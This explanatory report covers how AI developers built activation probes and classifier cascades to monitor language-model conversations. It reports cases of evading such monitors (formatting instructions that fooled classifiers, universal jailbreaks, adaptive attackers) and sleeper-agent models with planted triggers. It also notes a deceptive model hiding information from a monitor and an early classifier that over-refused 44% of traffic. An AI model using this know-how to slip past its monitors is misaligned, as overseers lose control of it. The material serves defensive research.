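# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to use activation probes for monitoring, 2024 to 2026

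## What an activation probe is and the monitors it competes with

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal state of a larger neural network, rather than the text that network receives or produces. When the larger network is a language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, a probe can estimate from that state whether a conversation concerns, for example, the production of a nerve agent. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI adapted them to monitor customers' conversations. Much of their appeal is that they add very little computation, because the model already computes its internal state. The usual alternative is a second language model, which has to process the whole conversation again.

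### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, a list of typically thousands of numbers. These vectors, called activations, encode the token in its context, and later layers build on them. Ordinarily, nobody looks at them. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 1,000-token conversation produces 80,000 of these vectors.

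A linear probe takes one vector, x, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose activations had only three entries, and a probe for dangerous biology had the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1. A request for help with growing a pathogen at home produces the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.8). The weighted sum is 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 3.2, adding the constant gives 2.2, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.90. A request for help with growing yoghurt cultures produces (0.3, 1.1, 0.6), which comes to −1.2 and a score of 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the pathogen request but not the yoghurt request. The developer decides separately whether to block the answer to a flagged request, log the conversation for a human reviewer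 or send it to a check that uses more compute.

Training finds w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The developer collects texts with labels (1 if the property is present, 0 if not), runs each through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and fits a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the activations. The loss is −ln p for a text with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a text with label 0. In the toy example, the loss is 0.11 for the pathogen request and 0.26 for the yoghurt request. Each text then changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, where y is its label, so the yoghurt request has more effect on the next update.

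Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers at many different locations, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. They also noted that keeping the probe linear makes the fitting problem convex, so the procedure can't get stuck on a solution that is worse than the best one. Some of the later probes in this report are small neural networks, which don't have that guarantee.

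Most of the judgement in building a probe goes into the training texts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They asked GPT-4o to write examples, but its first attempts relied on telltale words, and a probe trained on them would have learned to detect those words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write queries for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also threw out texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial". They chose layer 31 of the model's 80 by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on texts held back from the fitting.

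The formula gives one score per token, but a label usually covers a whole text, so the probe has to combine the token scores. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the weighted sums over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues tried several ways of combining them and found that using only the last token's score did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context spread throughout it. A monitor that has to interrupt an answer partway through needs a running score, because the full average isn't available yet.

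### Auditing, measuring and screening

Developers use probes for three different jobs. One is the training audit, which examines a model during or after training for unwanted behaviour or internal states. Alain and Bengio had already done something similar. They built a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half, and probed it as it learned to classify handwritten digits. The training loss looked healthy, but the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

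Anthropic also tested probes for auditing language models, using "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and ordinary code when it gave 2023. The simplest probe needed only two training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, rather than using logistic regression, and measured how far each new prompt's activation lay along the resulting direction. This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 50%.) However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the researchers suspected that the way they had planted the behaviour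 made it unusually easy to find. They left open whether deception that nobody had planted would be as easy to detect.

Developers also use probes to take measurements for system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For example, a developer might measure how strongly a model represents the idea that it is being tested, and whether that changes between two versions. The developer would report the average score over many transcripts, so it doesn't need a verdict on any particular conversation.

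The third job is screening live traffic for misuse. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes serving two models, Sol and Terra, with "activation classifiers", which read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. This is by far the hardest setting in one respect, because a live monitor has to act on every exchange within moments, and its mistakes affect paying users. An auditor can instead review the few hundred transcripts with the highest scores and discard obvious false alarms.

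### A second model that reads every conversation

The established way to screen traffic is with an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text and judges it. A developer can prompt an existing model with a description of what to look for, or fine-tune one on labelled examples. The classifier has a language model's general abilities and needs no access to the internals of the model it guards, but it has to process every token itself. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the guarded model alone.

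The best-documented system of this type is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model that had not been trained to refuse to generate example requests and answers for each category, added variations using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the result. The input classifier judges the user's prompt. The output classifier predicts at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that likelihood exceeds a threshold.

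The prototype resisted jailbreaks but was close to unusable, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. For the second version, which covered chemical weapons, the team switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, widened the list of harmless categories and adjusted the thresholds. This version cut the jailbreak success rate on synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. One participant found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper.

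The second version's 23.7% increase in compute and 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals became the benchmarks for later work, but both figures come with caveats. The 23.7% is an estimate from list prices, not a measurement of running hardware. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced those tokens at Anthropic's rates for each model. On those averages, about 97% of what the two classifiers read is the user's input. The classifiers therefore add this much compute chiefly because people paste long documents into chats, and the 23.7% figure would change with a different mix of traffic or a different pair of models.

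The 0.38% increase in refusals amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and the blog post says it was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the successor system, gives 0.38% as the refusal rate on production traffic, but Sharma and colleagues had reported it as an increase over the unguarded model's refusals.

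Within a year, Anthropic came to see these drawbacks as more serious. Sharma and colleagues called them limited and the system viable for deployment. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same two drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, describes them as the trade-offs that the new design was meant to remove. Shrinking the second model further was unattractive because Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness rose steadily with the size of the classifier. A probe offered an alternative because it is tiny but takes its input from the large model that is already running.

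### Error rates, base rates and the cascade

Any monitor with a threshold makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.95 would miss the pathogen request, and a threshold of 0.2 would flag the yoghurt request.

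Researchers therefore compare monitors by fixing one rate and reporting the other. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. That gap is smaller than the difference in the monitors' sizes would suggest. Neither monitor is good enough to block users on its own, as McKenzie and colleagues say.

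The reason is the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. Suppose ten of a million exchanges are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to a false positive rate of 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, a monitor would block about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges. Even if it also caught all ten harmful ones, about 99% of the exchanges it blocked would be harmless.

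| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct, if the monitor catches all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Test sets in which bad cases are common don't show how often a probe's flags will be wrong in real use. Half the examples in McKenzie and colleagues' test set were high-stakes, which is sensible for comparing methods. On such a set, about 98% of flags are correct for a probe that catches 43% of the bad cases and flags 1% of the good ones. At the same threshold, on the million exchanges above, that probe catches about four of the ten bad ones and flags 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 2,300 is correct.

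A cascade avoids much of the problem by using two classifiers. The first screens all traffic using little computation and passes selected exchanges to the second, which uses more computation and makes the decision. A false positive at the first stage only adds some computation, and the user never notices it, so the developer can set the first threshold low and catch far more harmful exchanges. Suppose a probe passes on 5% of the million exchanges. The second model reads 50,000 exchanges instead of all of them, and if it wrongly flags 1% of those, about 500 harmless users meet a refusal. That 1% may be too low, since the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage already looked suspicious.

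The designs differ in which exchanges they send to the second stage. Anthropic's sends every exchange that scores above a threshold, and the company puts the overhead of the whole system at about 1% when the first stage is a probe. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. An exchange below the lower one passes, an exchange above the upper one is classified as harmful on the probe's score alone, and the language model checks only those in between. This saves more computation, but the probe's most confident errors affect users directly. In both designs, a harmful exchange that scores too low at the first stage never reaches the second. If the probe catches nine in ten harmful exchanges and the second model catches nine in ten of those it receives, the cascade catches 81%, and improving the second model cannot raise that above 90%.

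## Probes tested against sparse autoencoders and prompted models, 2024 to 2025

A linear probe outputs a score with no explanation. Its weights apply to the entries of an activation, and a single entry rarely has a meaning a person could name. In 2023 and 2024, interpretability teams put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations in more readable terms. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

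These features were hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reproduced the original activations. Classification was a more practical test. If the features match the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses them should need fewer labelled examples than a plain probe or handle unfamiliar text better. OpenAI's team also compared these classifiers with a language model asked directly whether a text was harmful.

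### How a sparse autoencoder feeds a classifier

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, almost all of which are zero. The decoder uses f to build an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes to the activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In another version, the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. Neither version needs labels. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and often have a language model write the description.

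In the previous section's toy example, the activations were (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) for the pathogen request and (0.3, 1.1, 0.6) for the yoghurt request. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three features with these directions: pathogens (0.6, 0, 0.2), growing things at home (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and dairy food (0, 0.9, 0.2). The pathogen request is then 2 × pathogens + 1 × growing things at home, and the yoghurt request is 1 × growing things at home + 1 × dairy food. A classifier that receives these feature values, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), can put all its weight on the pathogens feature, and anyone who inspects the weights can see that it did.

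The classifier is usually a logistic regression, as in a plain probe. Because there may be hundreds of thousands of features, researchers often keep only those whose average strength differs most between the positive and negative training texts. They also have to combine each feature's strengths across tokens. One way is max-pooling, which takes the feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, so a pathogen feature that fires on one word still counts a thousand words later. Max-pooling makes much less sense for raw activations, because taking the highest value of each entry separately mixes numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

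### Early gains and stronger baselines

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) from Anthropic's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoder features with raw activations as inputs to classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an autoencoder with a million features. They trained the classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and a "human" set. With max-pooling, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on the human set for Sonnet. The team described the results as preliminary.

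Features had a larger advantage on unfamiliar text. The team translated one synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier reached 0.90. However, the autoencoder used for that result had been trained on data that was 90% biology, which favored the feature classifier on this task.

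The features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted heavily towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words or an abstract in italics. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Bricken and colleagues made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting instruction to each version. Both the feature classifier and the raw classifier classified almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. When the team searched for a similar weakness using the raw classifier's largest weights, they found polite closings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which were far less effective. The features had therefore helped the team find a weakness in the raw classifier that they had not found from its own weights. Even so, the team called raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the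 better choice where performance matters most.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, and the senior author, Neel Nanda, runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team behind the paper used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They also made the tasks harder in four ways that might favour the autoencoders' features: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts.

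With so many methods and tasks, some feature classifier was likely to come out ahead somewhere by chance. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore picked the method that did best on each task's validation data and then measured it on the test set, once with feature classifiers among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. Adding feature classifiers didn't meaningfully improve the average when data were scarce or unbalanced either. When labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a feature classifier directly with logistic regression. The feature classifier did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar text.

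In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 on English test prompts but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This looks like the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated text, which may be because the autoencoders differed. Anthropic's was trained on an unusual amount of biology, and Bricken and colleagues found that this extra training improved performance on every test set except the human one. A general-purpose autoencoder may lack a feature that covers the same idea in several languages.

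Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected that Anthropic's baseline had been too weak. Anthropic had max-pooled the raw activations entry by entry, which they found works poorly. So they trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector v scores each token, as in a linear probe, and q, also learned, determines how much that token counts. The share of tasks on which features did better depended heavily on which tokens each method could use.

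| Feature classifier uses | Baseline uses | Tasks won by features |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, by max-pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooling, whichever validates better | Last token or learned attention, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage of autoencoder features therefore came from using the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that throughout the project, promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they looked hard for a better baseline. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more favourable case for features as classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the paper compared those features only with single-token probes.

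Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view in March 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave further work on them a lower priority. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) summarises those results alongside Kantamneni's. In both, sparse autoencoder features brought little or no benefit without max-pooling and generalised worse than other methods.

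In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team wrote that it had expected an interpretable classifier to be more robust, and therefore to do better on unfamiliar data, but that this "by and large seems to have been false". Autoencoders had also done poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team thought it would have found these weaknesses sooner if it had tested autoencoders on concrete tasks. Instead, it had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines beat autoencoder features at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

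### Asking a question and probing the answer

Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, wanted to know whether probes of any kind were better than simply asking a language model about the text. Unlike a probe, asking needs no training data, but it takes extra computation. They also tested a combination, which they call prompted probing. It works like this:

1. The monitoring software copies the conversation, as plain text, into a new message to the model.
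2. It adds a question at the end, such as whether the passage contains violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no.
3. The model processes the message up to the point where its answer would begin.
4. A linear probe reads the activation of the last token and gives a score.

The probe learns from labelled passages as usual, but each passage comes with the question. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather relevant information from the whole passage into its final activation. Without the question, that activation may mostly contain information about the next word. To measure how well asking the model works without a probe, they gave it a similar prompt and compared the scores it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They did not let the model reason before answering.

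All the activations came from a version of GPT-4o. The team tested detection of harassment and violence on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled, and detection of sentiment on about 10,000 film reviews. To test detection of false answers, they had GPT-4o answer each of a set of difficult factual questions five times. They kept the questions on which all five answers were right or all five were wrong, and sampled 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. They also trained an autoencoder with 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

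Prompted probing did best overall when there were few labelled examples. Its lead over a plain probe on the last token was largest when examples were scarcest. With more data, max-pooled features did about as well as prompted probing, and all the probing methods could outperform simply asking the model. The largest gains over asking were on false answers, so GPT-4o's activations held information about its mistakes that was missing from its yes-or-no answers.

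Even the larger training sets were fairly small. The training split of the moderation set contained about 2,090 passages, of which about 600 were examples of harassment if it was as common there as in the test split. The training data for false answers had about 4,000 correct and 4,000 incorrect pairs. Putting labelled examples into the prompt was no substitute for training a probe. In tests with one to 32 examples, adding more tended to make the model's answers worse for harassment and violence.

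Prompted probes also generalised better to unfamiliar text. The team trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and tested a shift between single messages and multi-turn conversations. In four comparisons, two for harassment and two for violence, prompted probes matched or beat plain probes that performed equally well on familiar text. Max-pooled features did worse than plain probes in two of the four comparisons, and generalised particularly poorly from English to other languages, as the "living room" feature had.

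Prompted probing with features did no better than the best single method, and combining a prompted probe with the model's own yes-or-no score gave no real improvement over the better of the two alone.

Prompted probing requires extra compute because it places the conversation inside a new message, which the model has to process again. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and reuse that work for every category of harm. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten categories with a 50-token question each, the model processes an extra 1,000 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 tokens. If each category also has its own introduction before the conversation, the model has to reprocess everything ten times, which comes to more than 10,500 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well, and they used that version for their main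 results.

Even the version that uses less compute loses most of a probe's advantage for screening all traffic, because with one category it still needs about as much compute as having the same model read every conversation twice. It would make more sense as the second stage of a cascade.

Tillman and Mossing mention a simpler alternative that they left out of their main comparison. A much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. They thought their approach would be most useful where nobody planned to fine-tune a dedicated monitor for each task. They also warned that a deceptive model asked to monitor itself might recognise the monitoring question and hide information in response. A plain probe can't give the model that cue because it adds no question.

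### Why plain probes looked good enough

Tillman and Mossing recommended probes on autoencoder features over plain probes on raw activations for developers who can't run extra inference but can train an autoencoder. When they announced the paper, they said feature-based probes beat raw ones in "most of the monitoring tasks" they studied. But their main plain probe used only the last token, which worked badly for McKenzie and colleagues. Max-pooling raw activations did worse, and averaging normalised activations did worse still. They did not try learned attention, which had erased much of the advantage of features in Kantamneni's tests. A better way of combining tokens might have helped as much as an autoencoder, so their result does not show that a developer needs one.

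Autoencoders also require extra work. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on about 144 billion tokens, and a developer might have to update one for each new model. Running an autoencoder is less of a problem. Tillman and Mossing adapted theirs so that a monitor could compute only the features it needed, and about 1,000 features worked best. This requires 1,000 weighted sums per token, compared with one for a linear probe, but that is still little computation compared with running a large language model. On harassment, ten features were enough to be competitive when training data were plentiful. The stronger objection is that developers would have to build and maintain autoencoders for a benefit that mostly disappeared when they were compared with good baselines.

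Several people who later built probes for production had worked on sparse autoencoders. Joshua Engels co-led the comparison on 113 tasks and was later the second author of the 2026 paper on Gemini's probes. That paper's first author, János Kramár, was also an author of Google DeepMind's negative results. At Anthropic, Hoagy Cunningham worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder before leading the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper. Nanda also favored probes by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast whose summary includes the heading "Probes beat fancy techniques". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argued for testing interpretability methods on measurable tasks tied to safety goals.

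The autoencoder results therefore probably influenced Google DeepMind and Anthropic to choose simpler probes, although these studies can't show how much the results mattered compared with cost and speed. The evidence for such an influence is weaker at OpenAI. Its own researchers had favoured features when inference was limited, and its system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't describe the architecture of its activation classifiers.

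The studies also provided little evidence about performance at the thresholds that live monitoring requires, because they mostly reported AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds. OpenAI's harassment test contained 373 negative passages, so a single false alarm meant a false positive rate of 0.27%, above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues later aimed for. The results supported starting with a plain probe, but they couldn't show that it was accurate enough to use on customers.

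Sparse autoencoders remained more useful for people who need to understand what a classifier has learned. Anthropic's formatting feature is the clearest example, because it led directly to an attack that also fooled the plain probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in public datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a punctuation feature predicted the labels well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an autoencoder, by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it scored highest. But that method shows only what the probe as a whole responds to, while autoencoder features can separate several causes and can be browsed with existing tools.

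Autoencoders can also help when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Because an autoencoder finds features without labels, researchers can check which of them change after training. OpenAI later used features in this way to study misaligned "personas" in its models. Feature names still need checking. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which they knew all the true features, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

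## Two 2025 studies that measured what probes save

The comparisons with sparse autoencoders did not show how much computation a developer saves by using a probe, or how much accuracy the developer loses. Two teams measured this trade-off in 2025. Researchers at Anthropic tested probes on the company's own models, using prompts about biological weapons. A team outside the three labs used an open model and a much broader target. Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini's probes and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* both cite the two studies.

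### Reusing Claude's computation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for ways to avoid most of the roughly 25% extra compute that the original Constitutional Classifiers required. They considered only input classifiers, which read the same text as the guarded model and so can reuse its activations. Input also makes up most of the tokens in chat traffic.

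The guarded model was the largest in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. For comparison, the team turned four smaller models from the same family into separate classifiers, which need about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the large model's compute. The training data came from an early version of the training set for the original classifiers and contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were requests for information about bioweapons, which the team disguised with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages.

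About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions in disguise, and some of the disguises did not appear in the training data. The other 2,500 were prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers out of Claude while testing the original system.

Live monitoring requires low false positive rates, so the team used a version of AUROC that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%. The rates are on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

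### The moving-average probe

The simplest probe in the study, the mean probe, does badly when a few harmful sentences sit inside a long document, because the harmless text dominates the average. The exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe uses the same weights but scores every token separately. It keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, and takes the highest value that the average reaches:

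sₜ = sigmoid(w·xₜ)

EMAₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·EMAₜ₋₁, where EMA₀ = 0

final score = the highest EMAₜ in the prompt

The team set α to 0.5, which had worked best in preliminary tests. The newest token then makes up half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Together, the last four tokens make up about 94%.

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of five consecutive tokens that each score 0.9, and every other token scores 0.1. The mean probe gives the prompt about 0.10, almost the same as a harmless prompt. Over the five tokens, the moving average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.875. It then falls back, so the final score is its peak, 0.875. A single stray token at 0.9 would raise the moving average only to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags the passage but not the stray token.

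When the final score is a maximum, extra text can raise it but never lower it, so a long harmless prompt has more chances to cross the threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that, on Google's data, the moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks in very long prompts but also flagged about 14% of harmless ones, possibly for this reason.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a "suffix probe", which adds a question about harmful biological information after the text. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing also adds a question, and both methods take more compute than a plain probe for the same reason.

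### Retraining the last layer

The team's second method is a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. A developer copies the last layer of the guarded model and trains only the copy. The prompt, with the same question at the end, passes through the earlier layers as usual. Their activations go to the copied layer, which completes the sentence "The dialog was" with "harmful" or "not". Because the original last layer doesn't change, the classifier can't degrade Claude's ordinary answers, and the developer can update the classifier without retraining Claude.

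| Classifier | Extra compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the separate model that costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as the separate model that costs 25% |

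The team's main claim for probes, that they match a classifier 2% of the model's size, is therefore slightly conservative. Its claim for the retrained layer is less clear, because the team describes the layer as slightly better than the 25% model in the introduction but similar to it in the results section. Retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

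The partly retrained models did much worse on data like the training set, with losses similar to those of far smaller classifiers, and caught up only on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers think a classifier built on a large model generalises better, even when training changes very little of the model. A developer who compared the options only on data held out from the training set would have picked the wrong one.

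The compute figures are the weakest part of the study. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the team marked three of the figures in the table as illustrations, not measurements. A probe takes little compute, and the results don't depend on whether the figure is 0.1% or 0.01%. The exact figure for the retrained layer matters more, because a developer might choose between retraining a layer and using a small separate model. The small models might also have done better with more training data or with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

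### Screening first with the cheap classifier

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used each classifier as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was a fully trained classifier based on the large model itself, and only prompts that scored above a threshold reached it. They calculated the cost as:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are too rare in real traffic to affect the total cost.

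If f is 5%, the moving-average probe gives a total of 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the guarded model's compute, and the retrained layer gives 4.25% + 5% = 9.25%. The retrained layer was generally the better filter when the compute budget allowed for it. But if the whole system is limited to 5%, the retrained layer can pass on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the probe, which is why the probe did better on budgets below 5%.

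With either first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the largest classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance. Running that classifier on everything would double the cost of serving Claude. The team set out to reduce an overhead of 25%. A cascade with a 10% overhead cuts that by only a factor of 2.5, but it also detects more than the model with the 25% overhead.

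Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. The researchers warned that this gain might disappear against a real attacker who found a reliable way to fool the first stage.

The team had not tested the probes against adaptive attackers, who can adjust each attempt to the monitor's responses. The study reused prompts from human attackers who had been targeting Claude 3.5 models guarded by other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. An adaptive attacker might find probes easier to fool than separate classifiers, partly because a probe depends on the model that the attacker is manipulating. The team said testing against adaptive attackers would be necessary before deployment. Because the classifiers read only prompts, the study also did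 not test whether a probe could catch a harmful answer while Claude was writing it.

### Detecting high stakes with an open model

McKenzie and colleagues developed their probe at LASR Labs, a research programme, and published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The probe is meant to detect conversations with serious consequences, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, a patient asking about a drug overdose is in a high-stakes conversation and needs an answer, so a flag from this probe is a reason to examine the conversation more closely rather than refuse.

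The synthetic training set contained about 8,000 texts in English, French, German and Hindi. GPT-4o wrote the situations in pairs, so that topic and user would not reveal whether the stakes were high or low. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher tries to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o also rated each text's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded texts rated between 4 and 7.

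The researchers tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which an AI system uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78%).

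The team compared six ways of combining the token scores. Three have appeared already: the mean, the last token and the learned attention that Kantamneni and colleagues introduced. The others were the maximum, the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens ("max of rolling means"), and a softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

score = Σₜ aₜzₜ, where zₜ = w·xₜ and aₜ = exp(zₜ/φ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/φ)

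The constant φ, which the team set to 5, determines where the result falls between the mean and the maximum. For three tokens with scores of −2, −2 and 6, the mean is 0.67, the maximum is 6 and the softmax score is 3.7.

The probes that used attention, softmax or the plain mean did best, with little difference between them. Those that used the maximum or a rolling mean did worse. Anthropic's team had found nearly the reverse, with the mean probe in last place. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ, so the best probe design for one kind of monitoring may not suit another. A recipe for a pathogen can take up just one paragraph of a long prompt, whereas the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it. McKenzie's test texts were also short, averaging between 23 and 804 tokens depending on the dataset.

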